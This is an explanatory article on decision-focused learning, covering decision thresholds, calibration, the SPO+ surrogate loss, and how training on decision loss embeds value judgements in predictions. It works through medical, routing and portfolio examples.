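# Decision-focused learning and the separation of prediction from value judgement

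## Predictions, value judgements and the decisions that combine them

Decision-focused learning is a machine-learning method that trains a model to make predictions that lead to good decisions, as measured by an objective function someone has chosen in advance. Ordinary training aims only for accurate predictions. The method comes from operations research, the discipline used to plan delivery routes, stock levels and timetables, and it often improves decisions there. It also challenges the older idea that machines should estimate what will happen and people should judge how much it matters, because the model's training already includes someone's judgement of what matters.

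### The expected-cost model

A decision under uncertainty combines two things. One is a *prediction*, an estimate of an unknown quantity or of the probability of an outcome, given what one can observe. The other is a *value judgement*, a judgement of how good or bad the outcomes are relative to one another, which people in this field usually write down as costs. The standard model takes the probabilities from a predictor and the costs from a person. For each available action it multiplies the cost of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the smallest total:

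expected cost of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × cost of the action if that outcome occurs)

The costs need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Elkan also stresses that the best action can be the one that suits the less likely outcome. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% when it approves a legitimate card payment and loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyed customers, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. If a $1,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, approving it loses $31 on average and refusing it loses $18, so the bank should refuse even though the payment is 95% likely to be legitimate.

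According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), the decision maker needs to know only the probabilities about the world to do this sum. Once an agent who cares about average results has the correct probabilities given the observation, nothing else in the observation can improve the choice. This result is the formal basis for separating prediction from value judgement, since it means that a predictor needs to supply only probabilities. An agent who instead wants a guaranteed minimum result with, say, 95% probability can work from a set of likely outcomes.

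### The decision threshold

With only two actions the model reduces to a single cut-off. Take a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Let an unneeded treatment cost 1 unit and a missed case cost k units, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Treating is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Withholding treatment is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × k. Treating is cheaper when

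1 − p < kp, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + k).

The number k is the *cost ratio*, and 1/(1 + k) is the *decision threshold*. If a missed case is four times as bad as an unneeded treatment, k is 4 and the doctor should treat whenever the risk exceeds 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this kind of reasoning into medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues give the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same expression with k = B/H. The formula assumes that B and H do not change with p, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the events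 that the treatment aims to prevent.

A choice between two actions with two possible outcomes needs only one number to represent pain, money, time and fear, crude as that may seem. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to every cost, leaves the best decisions unchanged, and that any sensible two-by-two table of costs reduces to a single threshold. The hard part is determining k, which the formula does not supply.

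People can often work out k by thinking about the threshold directly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, which implies that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times worse than an unneeded biopsy.

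### One probability, two people

Vickers and colleagues also describe how patients' preferences differ. A younger man with school-age children may put finding a lethal cancer early above almost everything else, while another man may strongly dislike invasive procedures. Suppose both have a 15% risk, but the first has a cost ratio of 9 and the second a cost ratio of 4. A biopsy has an expected cost of 0.85 for either man. Not having one has an expected cost of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for the first and 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 for the second, so the first should have the biopsy and the second should not. The same predictor can serve both men because only their cost ratios differ.

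Decision thresholds can vary widely among real users. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that conservative surgery on a malignant tumour is 19 times as bad as advanced surgery on a benign one, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. Some of these clinicians would therefore choose advanced surgery for a woman with a 20% risk, and others would choose conservative surgery.

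### Judging a prediction

*Prediction error* is the gap between a prediction and what happens. If a journey forecast to take 30 minutes takes 40, the error is 10 minutes and the squared error is 100. An *accuracy-trained predictor* is trained to minimise some general measure of this error, averaged over many past cases.

One can learn very little about the quality of a probability forecast from a single case. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. *Calibration* is a property of a set of forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for each probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of the cases given that probability. For example, it rains on 60% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain.

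Calibration makes the threshold formula safe to use with a predictor that is far from perfect. If a calibrated predictor assigns a group of patients a risk of 0.3, thirty per cent of them are ill. For a doctor with a cost ratio of 4, the average loss per patient is therefore 0.7 if the whole group is treated and 1.2 if none of it is. These averages are correct even if the predictor has missed real differences between the patients. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates the general point with an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9, the best policy with perfect probabilities is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. The same policy is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast.

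But calibration alone is a weak standard. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are almost useless because they don't separate wet days from dry ones.

A *proper scoring rule* rewards both qualities. It measures the error in probability forecasts and is lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the true chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives a worse score of 0.30. The unsquared gap is not proper. In the same example it averages 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so it rewards exaggeration. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025)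 credits Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The logarithmic score (log loss), which is also proper, is commonly used to train predictors.

### Two ways to train for a decision

Many decisions involve far more than two actions. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gives the example of vehicle routing. A model predicts the travel time on every road in a network from the traffic, the weather and the date, and a solver then finds the quickest route. This is a *two-stage pipeline*, also called predict-then-optimize, in which a predictor is trained for accuracy and the best decision is then chosen given its predictions. The doctor who compares a predicted risk with 1/(1 + k) is using a very small two-stage pipeline. The second stage is *post-processing*, which applies a cost function to a finished prediction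 with no further training.

*Decision loss*, or regret, measures how well such a pipeline does its job. It is the extra cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, compared with the best decision had the truth been known:

decision loss = true cost of the decision made − true cost of the best decision

A model predicts 20 minutes for road A and 25 for road B, so a driver takes A. If A actually takes 30 minutes and B takes 25, the decision loss is 5 minutes. If A takes 24 and B takes 25, the prediction for A was still wrong, but the decision loss is zero because A was the faster road.

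*Decision-focused learning* trains the predictor to minimise decision loss instead of prediction error, and the result is a *decision-trained predictor*. In the routing case the training would penalise a wrong travel time only when it sends a driver down a slower road. A small example from the survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, shows how far the two measures can come apart. A person may take one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3, so the right choice is the second. Here are four possible predictions of the two values:

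| Predicted values | Squared error | Item taken | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 4 | 2 | second | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | second | 0 |

The first two predictions are equally accurate, but only one of them leads to a mistake. The last prediction has four times the squared error of either, yet it doesn't lead to a mistake.

The word "cost" can mislead here, because in routing the cost of each road is its travel time, which is a fact for the model to predict. The value judgement is that only travel time matters, and a driver who also minds tolls would need a different cost function. In the medical case, the value judgement is the number k. Decision loss is k for a missed case, 1 for an unneeded treatment and 0 for a correct decision, so anyone training a predictor on it has to choose k before training starts.

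### The appeal of dividing the labour

In a two-stage pipeline, the machine can stop after estimating the probability. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build a theory on the same split between prediction and judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, but the case for separating the two does not depend on economics.

Researchers can check a model's predictions against outcomes. ADNEX's developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and a later study tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. If one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour were picked at random, the model gave the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour about 91% of the time. A study of this kind could not show that 19 was the correct cost ratio and 1.5 a mistake. Van Calster and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical performance from usefulness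 for decisions, and insist that good statistical performance alone cannot justify using a model in the clinic.

Separating prediction from value judgement also leaves the person to weigh the costs and benefits. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell argues against software that outputs a verdict ("diseased", "not diseased") when it could output a risk. A verdict has a built-in threshold, so it treats every user as having the same costs, and it takes the decision away from the people who will live with the result. Harrell wants the weather service to give him the chance of rain rather than tell him whether to take an umbrella, because he wants "to be the one to make the tradeoff."

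Finally, the weights can change without retraining. If a patient becomes more worried about surgery, the threshold can be quickly recalculated and the predictor stays the same. An older way of getting costs into a classifier was to alter its training data. Standard learning methods in effect use a threshold of 0.5, and Elkan proved how to shift it by changing the mix of training examples. For a cost ratio of 4, only a quarter of the healthy patients are kept in the training set. Every new cost ratio then requires a new training set and a new classifier. Elkan recommended against this practice for the standard methods that the paper examined, because rebalancing had little effect on what they learned. Elkan recommended training on the data as given and then applying the costs to the estimated probabilities.

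### The challenge

All this would be hard to dispute if predictors were perfect, since a predictor with no error always leads to a decision loss of zero, as Mandi and colleagues observe. In practice nobody can train one, and training can minimise error by only one measure at a time. A *misspecified model*, one that cannot take the form of the true relation (such as a straight line fitted to a curve), has to be wrong somewhere, and someone must choose where. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial by Liu (2026), gives the example of a driver choosing between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost varies with conditions, summarised by a single number x. The model that fits the data best would have the driver switch roads at x = 4. The right place to switch is near x = 1, so the driver takes the wrong road everywhere in between, while a model with a visibly worse fit gets the switch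 right. Requiring a proper scoring rule still leaves a choice of errors, because such rules agree only about the perfect forecaster. Waghmare and Ziegel note that they rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Whether an error is tolerable depends on how bad its consequences are, which is a value judgement. Whoever trains the predictor has to settle which errors it will make before any user has named a cost ratio.

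## How training on decision loss changes what a predictor says

Decision-focused learning runs every training case through the decision that the prediction is for, and this determines which errors the predictor will make. The chosen decision loss therefore affects each correction to the model and can change numbers that look like plain estimates of fact.

### The training loop

A predictor uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the features of a case (the traffic, the weather, the date) into a prediction. Ordinary training compares each prediction with the truth and computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over the data set until the error stops falling.

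The decision-focused loop, as Mandi and colleagues set it out, puts a decision between the prediction and the correction. For each past case, the training program does four things:

1. It runs the model to predict the unknown costs, such as the travel time on every road.
2. It runs a solver to find the decision that would be best if those predictions were true.
3. It uses the true travel times to work out the decision loss.
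4. It passes the loss back through the solver to the model and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The fourth step uses the chain rule of calculus, which splits the gradient into three factors:

effect of a weight on the loss = (effect of the decision on the loss) × (effect of the prediction on the decision) × (effect of the weight on the prediction)

Standard software handles the first and last factors. The middle factor is hard to compute, partly because a solver is a search procedure, not a differentiable formula.

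The loop also takes a lot of computation. With a thousand past journeys and a hundred passes through the data, the solver has to run a hundred thousand times. Step 3 also requires the true travel times on roads the driver did not take, since nobody can identify the best route without them. Liu's tutorial lists incomplete knowledge of the true costs (here, the travel times) as a difficulty separate from the mathematics.

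Steps 2 and 3 depend on value judgements because both use the cost function. In the medical case, the cost ratio k sets the threshold in step 2 and the penalty for a missed case in step 3, so it affects every weight update in two ways.

### A loss with no useful gradient

Most of the theory concerns *linear* problems, in which the total cost is each unit cost multiplied by the amount used, added up. Let c be the list of true costs and ĉ the list of predicted costs. Let w be a decision, written for a route as a 1 for each road used and a 0 for every other road, and let w*(ĉ) be the best decision if ĉ were true. Then

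decision loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Elmachtoub and Grigas call this the SPO loss, after the "smart predict, then optimize" of their title.

The driver in the earlier example lost 5 minutes by choosing road A, which was predicted to take 20 minutes but took 30, over road B, which was correctly predicted to take 25. If the prediction for A had been 21, or even 24.9, the driver would still have taken A and lost 5 minutes. With any prediction above 25, the driver would have taken B and lost nothing. The loss is therefore constant on either side of 25, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at 25, where it does not exist. At a prediction of 20, the gradient cannot be used to tell that 26 would be better. The gradient of squared error, by contrast, is proportional to the error, so stepping against it moves the prediction towards 30.

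The same thing happens in larger linear problems. The permitted decisions form a shape with flat sides, and at least one best decision always lies at a corner. The shape has finitely many corners, so as the predictions change, the decision stays at one corner and then jumps to another. Liu's tutorial describes the space of possible predictions as divided into cones, one for each corner, and every prediction inside a cone leads to the same decision. Averaging over uncertain true costs doesn't change this, because a small change in the prediction inside a cone leaves the decision the same whatever the true costs are.

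A model that predicts a cost of zero for every road makes all routes look equally good. If decision loss were calculated from the best of the tied routes, this uninformative prediction would always have a loss of zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the worst of the tied decisions is taken.

### Surrogates and smoothing

Elmachtoub and Grigas get around the missing gradient with a substitute loss, or *surrogate*, called SPO+. They derive it by loosening the decision loss in steps, none of which can make it smaller. They begin with the worst true cost among the decisions that look best under the prediction, then add and subtract twice the predicted cost, which changes nothing because those decisions all have the same predicted cost. Next they let the maximum range over all permitted decisions. Finally they replace the predicted cost of the decision that looks best with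 the predicted cost of the decision that really is best. The result is

SPO+ loss = [maximum over permitted w of (c − 2ĉ) · w] + 2ĉ · w*(c) − c · w*(c)

In the two-road example, B is truly faster by 5 minutes, and the SPO+ loss simplifies to 5 minus twice the predicted gap (A's predicted time minus B's), or zero if that is negative. Predictions of 20 minutes for A and 25 for B give a loss of 15. If B's prediction stays at 25, each extra minute predicted for A reduces the loss by 2, until A's prediction reaches 27.5 and the loss is zero. The loss falls steadily instead of dropping suddenly when A's prediction reaches 25, where the decision first becomes correct. Because it keeps falling past that point, it also builds in a safety margin of 2.5 minutes, half the true gap.

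Following the ramp can still produce inaccurate predictions, because any prediction for A of 27.5 minutes or more has zero loss, even 300, and adding the same number of minutes to both predictions does not change the loss.

SPO+ is convex in the prediction, so training a linear model can't get stuck at a false low point. Computing its slope takes only one extra run of the solver for each case, on the costs 2ĉ − c. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ leads to the right decisions if the model can take any form, the true distribution is known, and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around an average that has a single best decision. Under these conditions, the SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts the true average costs. Squared error is also lowest there, even without continuity or symmetry. Both kinds of training therefore give the same predictor in this ideal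 case, and the choice of loss matters only when the model is misspecified or the data are limited. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, later worked out how close the SPO+ loss must be to its minimum to guarantee that the decision loss is within a given distance of its own minimum.

Another approach is to smooth the decision itself by adding a small quadratic penalty to the solver's objective during training. The best "route" is then a blend of roads that shifts gradually as the predictions change. Mandi and colleagues describe one such method, which removes the penalty when the model goes into use. If the penalty is 5 times the sum of the squared traffic shares, predictions of 20 minutes for A and 25 for B send three quarters of the traffic down A and the rest down B. Raising A's prediction by a minute moves another 5% of the traffic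 to B, so the gradient is useful again. But if the penalty is only 1 times that sum, all the traffic goes down A, and the loss is as flat as before. In *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) also found this in simulations of picking the best item from a list, where the gradient of the decision loss vanished whenever the penalty weight was below 1. A heavier penalty restores the gradient but makes the training problem differ more from the real one.

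Another method is to add random noise to the predictions, solve the problem many times and average the decisions. A small rise in the prediction for A then slightly lowers the share of runs in which the solver picks A. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) describes such noise as the only method that works for problems with whole-number decisions, although Elmachtoub and Grigas designed SPO+ to handle those problems too.

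Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Decision-Making*, remove the solver from the model's training. They generate artificial predictions near each true value, compute the decision loss of each, and fit a simple curved function to the results, which the model then trains on. The forms they chose for this function illustrate how decision loss differs from squared error. Some quantities get more weight than others, such as the value of an item that only just makes the selection. Errors in different quantities can interact. Overestimates can also increase the loss more or less than underestimates do, since overrating the best item is harmless but underrating it may lead to a worse decision.

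### Which errors the gradient leaves out

For squared error, the gradient with respect to the predictions is the prediction error, ĉ − c, up to a constant. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) show in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that the gradient of the decision loss is the same error with the parts that cannot alter the decision filtered out.

Their problem has an objective with a known curved part plus a linear part whose costs the model predicts, subject to linear constraints. The result holds under three conditions. The known part must curve upwards in every direction, so that there is a single best decision and it moves smoothly. The constraints that currently bind (a fixed total, say, or a capacity that is full) must not duplicate one another. And each binding inequality must bind firmly, so that a small change in the predictions does not release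 it. Then

gradient of the decision loss = P(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

Here H is the curvature of the objective and J lists the binding constraints. The formula first rescales the error, enlarging it in directions where the objective is flat and so the decision moves easily. It then projects the error onto the *tangent space*, the set of directions in which the decision can move without breaking a binding constraint.

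For example, a firm might divide its freight among three routes, with shares that must add up to 1 and the same curvature for each route. The model overestimates the three travel times by 6, 3 and 0 minutes. The filter subtracts the average error of 3 minutes and leaves +3, 0 and −3, divided by the curvature. It discards the shared 3 minutes because adding the same amount to every route gives the firm no reason to move freight. If the third route is so slow that it would carry nothing even after a small change in the predictions, the filter drops its error and leaves +1.5 and −1.5 for the other two, again divided by the curvature.

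Training does not correct the errors that the filter discards. Lee, Jin and Lee present this as the structural advantage of decision-focused learning, and they have a good argument for the decision in question, since a limited model can concentrate on the errors that affect it. But the discarded errors remain in the predictions. The estimate for the unused third route could be an hour too long without changing the gradient. This holds only while the same constraints bind. If the error changed enough to bring the third route into use, different constraints would bind and the error would start to affect the gradient.

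The theorem doesn't apply directly to purely linear problems, which have no curvature. Lee, Jin and Lee add a small quadratic term to create curvature, but find that the signal can still be too weak. They then put back a fraction of the component that the filter removed, which they call normal injection. Their method for linear problems therefore trains partly on errors that have no immediate effect on the decision.

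Value judgements enter the gradient through the filter. The curvature H comes from the objective, so it depends on how the decision maker weighs one consideration against another. The constraints J come from what the decision maker will permit. Two people with different objectives would apply different filters to the same prediction errors, and a limited model trained for one could end up with different weights from a model trained for the other.

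### Scale and level

Multiplying all the predicted costs by ten does not change a decision with a linear objective. The driver takes road A whether the predictions are 20 and 25 minutes or 200 and 250. More generally, the decision loss of αĉ equals the decision loss of ĉ for every positive α. Training on decision loss therefore cannot determine the scale of the predictions, so a number labelled "minutes" may not be in minutes.

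The scale of the true costs does matter, because the same wrong decision has a larger regret when the true costs are larger, so cases with high stakes count for more in training (*A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, 2026). When predictions lead to the right choice, SPO+ can still penalize them for having too small a scale, but not for having too large a one. For the two roads, predictions of 3 and 2.5 minutes lead to the right choice but have an SPO+ loss of 4, because the half-minute gap is too small. Predictions of 300 and 250 minutes have no loss.

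Training on decision loss can also make the general level of a forecast wrong. A battery operator makes money from the difference between low and high electricity prices, so a forecast that is too high by the same amount in every hour may lead to much the same trades. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) studied such trading on India's day-ahead market and found that decision-focused losses determine the level of the forecast only weakly. With limited training, the level could end up much too high. This matters when someone processes the forecast before using it. If the true prices are 90 and 110, the forecast is 190 and 210, and the market caps prices at 150, then applying the cap makes the forecast 150 in both hours. This reduces the prediction error but removes the price difference on which the battery relies. The study found that adding a squared-error term to the training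 loss constrains the level.

Decision loss constrains risk predictions slightly more, because the decision threshold is a fixed point on the probability scale. With a threshold of 0.2, the loss distinguishes a prediction of 0.19 from one of 0.21, but not one of 0.21 from one of 0.99.

### A worked example with three groups

Suppose a clinic sees three groups of patients of equal size, labelled x = 0, 1 and 2, whose true risks of a disease are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80. The clinic wants a simple model, so it predicts risk with a straight line in x. No straight line passes through all three risks, so the model is misspecified.

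The usual way to fit a line for accuracy is least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. Here it gives the line 0.35x, which predicts risks of 0.00, 0.35 and 0.70 for the three groups. The errors are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10.

Now take a doctor with a cost ratio of 4, and so a threshold of 0.2. The expected cost for each patient is 1 − p with treatment and 4p without it:

| Group | True risk | Cost of treating | Cost of not treating | Best decision |
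|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | do not treat |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.60 | do not treat |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.20 | treat |

The least-squares line predicts 0.35 for group 1, which is above the threshold, so the doctor treats those patients. That is a mistake, with a regret of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 per patient. The decisions for the other two groups are correct.

The line 0.05 + 0.10x gives predicted risks of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. Only group 2's is above 0.2, so all three decisions are correct and the regret is zero. The line is perfect as measured by decision loss, but its predicted risk for group 2 is 25%, when 80% of the patients in that group have the disease.

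A second doctor has a cost ratio of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The best decisions are the same as before, because the true risks of 0.10 and 0.15 are below both thresholds and 0.80 is above both. The least-squares line now leads to the correct decision for everyone, since 0.35 is below 0.5 and 0.70 is above it. But the line that was perfect for the first doctor predicts no risk above 0.25 for any group, so the second doctor treats nobody. In group 2, the expected loss is then 0.80 per patient instead of 0.20 with treatment, a regret of 0.60.

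The line −0.25 + 0.40x gives values of −0.25, 0.15 and 0.55, which become risks of 0.00, 0.15 and 0.55 if the clinic reports the negative value as zero. It leads to the right decision for every group at both thresholds, so neither doctor has to accept worse decisions for the other's sake.

| Line | Predicted risks | Mean squared error | Regret at k = 4 | Regret at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35x (least squares) | 0.00, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.25 in group 1 | none |
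| 0.05 + 0.10x | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.102 | none | 0.60 in group 2 |
| −0.25 + 0.40x, clipped at zero | 0.00, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.024 | none | none |

Training at k = 4 does not favor the third line over the second, because any line that is below 0.2 for the first two groups and above 0.2 for the last has a decision loss of zero. Incidental things such as the starting weights determine which of these lines the clinic ends up with.

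A surrogate does break the tie: training on SPO+ at k = 4 with a large sample of individual patients would produce the line −0.40 + 0.50x, which gives 0.00, 0.10 and 0.60 after clipping. This line happens to suit the second doctor too, but the extra room comes from the safety margin in the SPO+ formula, which depends only on k = 4. A third doctor with a cost ratio of 0.5, and so a threshold of about 0.67, should treat group 2 but would not do so using this line. The least-squares line would lead to the right decision for that group.

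The example depends on the model being a straight line. If the clipping at zero were part of the model during training, least squares would choose −0.50 + 0.65x, which gives 0.00, 0.15 and 0.80 and works for all three doctors. A slightly more flexible model would thus remove the conflict between accuracy and good decisions. The conflict remains where no such model is available, or where the clinic insists on a simple model that doctors can check by hand.

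### Forecasts of share prices

A study of investment portfolios shows the same distortion in real data. Lee, Jeon, Bae and Lee (2025), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, examined the standard method for dividing money among shares, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor chooses the portfolio w that maximises

w · μ − λ × (variance of the portfolio)

where μ is the list of expected returns and λ is the investor's *risk aversion*, the weight placed on avoiding ups and downs. The expected returns are a matter of fact, at least in principle, and λ is a value judgement.

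Without constraints on the portfolio, the gradient of the decision loss is the error in the forecast returns multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix (the table of how the shares vary together) and divided by 2λ. This is Lee, Jin and Lee's formula without the projection that constraints require. Unlike with squared error, which treats each share's error separately, the effect of an error about one share depends on how that share moves with the others.

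The researchers used daily returns from 2010 to 2024 for two sets of American stocks, the Dow Jones 30 and the S&P 100. They trained a neural network to predict the next day's returns from the previous 60 days, using a blend of squared error and decision loss. They varied the proportions from pure squared error to pure decision loss, at four levels of risk aversion. As the proportion of decision loss increased, regret fell and prediction error rose. The best portfolios usually came from training on a blend of the two losses.

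The networks overestimated the returns of shares that went into the portfolio and underestimated those of shares left out, and this gap widened as decision loss got more weight. One comparison at λ = 1 covered the three shares with the largest average holdings and the three with the smallest. With squared error, the forecasts for all six fluctuated around the true values. With pure decision loss, the forecasts for the top three were 0.5 to 1.5 too high on the paper's scale, and those for the bottom three were too low by similar amounts, throughout the test period.

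The researchers' explanation, multiplication by the inverse covariance matrix, cannot fully account for the pattern. Their formula applies to the unconstrained problem, where the decision loss is still lowest when the forecasts equal the true returns. In the experiments, however, holdings could not be negative and had to add up to the whole fund. A simpler explanation, suggested by the projection theorem, is that once a share has reached the largest holding allowed or dropped out of the portfolio, a more extreme forecast for it does not change the decision, so training does not make the forecast less extreme.

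As risk aversion (λ) increased, the network's predicted returns became less spread out. According to the researchers, a very cautious investor's portfolio depends mostly on the variances, so sharp distinctions between expected returns bring little benefit. This is sensible for that investor's portfolio, but it makes the network's estimate of what a share will earn tomorrow depend on how much the investor dislikes risk.

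The forecasts also weakened the effect of the investor's stated preference. With a limit of 20% on any one share, a fund must hold at least five. The networks trained on squared error led to portfolios averaging 6.1 shares at the lowest risk aversion and 7.5 at the highest, as one would expect if more cautious investors diversify more. The networks trained on decision loss led to exactly five shares at every level of risk aversion. Exaggerated forecasts can have this effect because multiplying all the expected returns by ten leads to the same portfolio as dividing λ by ten. With forecasts ten times too large, an investor who asks for λ = 5 gets the portfolio that correct forecasts would produce for λ = 0.5.

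Lee, Jeon, Bae and Lee call the biases "features, not flaws". That description is fair if the forecasts are used only in this solver, with this objective and these constraints, but not if an analyst reads them as expected returns.

### Three places where values can sit

Value judgements can be in three parts of a decision-focused learning system, and much of the disagreement about the method comes from not distinguishing these parts.

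Users' values are most visible in the explicit objective that someone gives the solver when making a decision. The doctor's cost ratio and the investor's λ both belong here. Anyone who uses the system can read these numbers, argue about them and change them in seconds. In a two-stage pipeline, users state their values only in this objective, although choosing squared error over another measure of accuracy also favours some errors over others.

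In decision-focused learning, the cost ratio appears in the training code, and a doctor who receives the finished model may never see it. Changing the ratio requires retraining the model.

Values are hardest to notice in the predictor's outputs. A predicted risk of 25% for group 2 does not show that it came from a cost ratio of 4. Comparing the predictions with outcomes would show that they are wrong, since 80% of the patients given that risk turn out to be ill. But it would not show whose costs were responsible, because many cost ratios are compatible with the same line.

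Values in the training loss do not always affect the predictions. Under the conditions of Elmachtoub and Grigas, if a model can represent the true relation and has plenty of data, SPO+ training leads it to predict the true average costs, and its predictions do not reflect the objective used to train it. Pure decision loss does not guarantee this even then, because every prediction that leads to the same decisions as the true averages also has the lowest possible loss, and some of those predictions are wildly wrong.

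The three can also be inconsistent. When the second doctor sets the threshold to 0.5, the explicit objective has a cost ratio of 1, but the model still has the weights it learned at a cost ratio of 4. The software will accept the new threshold without a warning and will not recommend treatment for any patient.

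## How much decisions improve, and under what conditions

Compared with decision-focused learning, training predictors for accuracy makes decisions no worse in some problems and much worse in others. The difference depends mostly on whether the model can fit the true relation and how much data is available to fit it.

### When accuracy is enough

In a linear problem, the average cost of a decision depends only on the average of each unit cost:

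average of (c · w) = (average of c) · w

where the averages are over all cases with the same observed features. Suppose road A takes 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability and road B always takes 26. A's average is 25, so a driver who wants the shortest journey on average takes A, and the spread of A's times makes no difference. A predictor that gives the true average for every set of features, called the *conditional mean*, therefore leads to the best possible decisions. Squared error is lowest there too, so with a well-specified model and enough data, decision-focused learning has nothing to add.

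Nonlinear costs are harder to handle. In an example from Liu's tutorial, a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. If each unit costs 2 to order and each missed sale costs 10, the shop should order enough to meet demand 80% of the time, because (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. An accurate forecast of average demand isn't enough to work out this quantity. A two-stage pipeline can find it, but its first stage has to predict the whole distribution of demand. An experiment that gives the two-stage pipeline only an average can therefore make decision-focused learning look better than it would against a full probability forecast.

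### Which method learns faster

When the model has the right form, training on the decision itself can be a slower way to learn good decisions than training on prediction. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows this with a very small problem. Each case has a feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and there are two options. One has the lower average cost when x is below 0, and the other when x is above 0. The model only has to learn the switching point θ, whose true value is 0. Switching at θ instead of 0 raises the average cost by θ²/2.

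Least squares estimates θ from all n cases, and its average regret is σ²/2n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the costs. Regret from minimising decision loss directly is harder to derive, so Hu and colleagues simulated it, with 500 repetitions at each of a range of sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. They found that this regret fell roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3). Ten times as much data therefore cuts regret by a factor of ten for the two-stage pipeline, but by a factor of only about 4.6 for direct training.

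The reason is that decision loss discards information. Least squares uses every case to place the line, even one with x near 1, where the right option is obvious. Decision loss on the training data changes only when θ moves past an observed value of x, so every θ between two neighbouring observations has the same loss. If the model has the right form, the errors that decision loss ignores also help locate the switching point.

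Hu and colleagues prove a general version for linear problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds on regret shrink like n^(−(1+α)/2) for the two-stage pipeline and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for direct training, where α is larger when near-ties between the best options are rarer. In the small example α is 1, which gives the exponents −1 and −2/3. If there is no limit on how common near-ties can be, α is 0 and both bounds shrink like 1/√n. Liu's tutorial credits Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, among others, with the same finding that direct training learns more slowly. Their paper *Estimate-then-optimize versus integrated-estimation-optimization* uses stochastic dominance to compare the methods' whole distributions of regret as well as their averages.

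### When the model is wrong

The ranking reverses when the model is misspecified. More data brings a predictor trained for accuracy closer to the best-fitting version of the model, which may not be the version that leads to the best decisions. In the clinic example, the first doctor, relying on the least-squares line, would still treat group 1 by mistake even with data on a million patients. Training directly on decision loss does approach the best decisions the model allows with more data.

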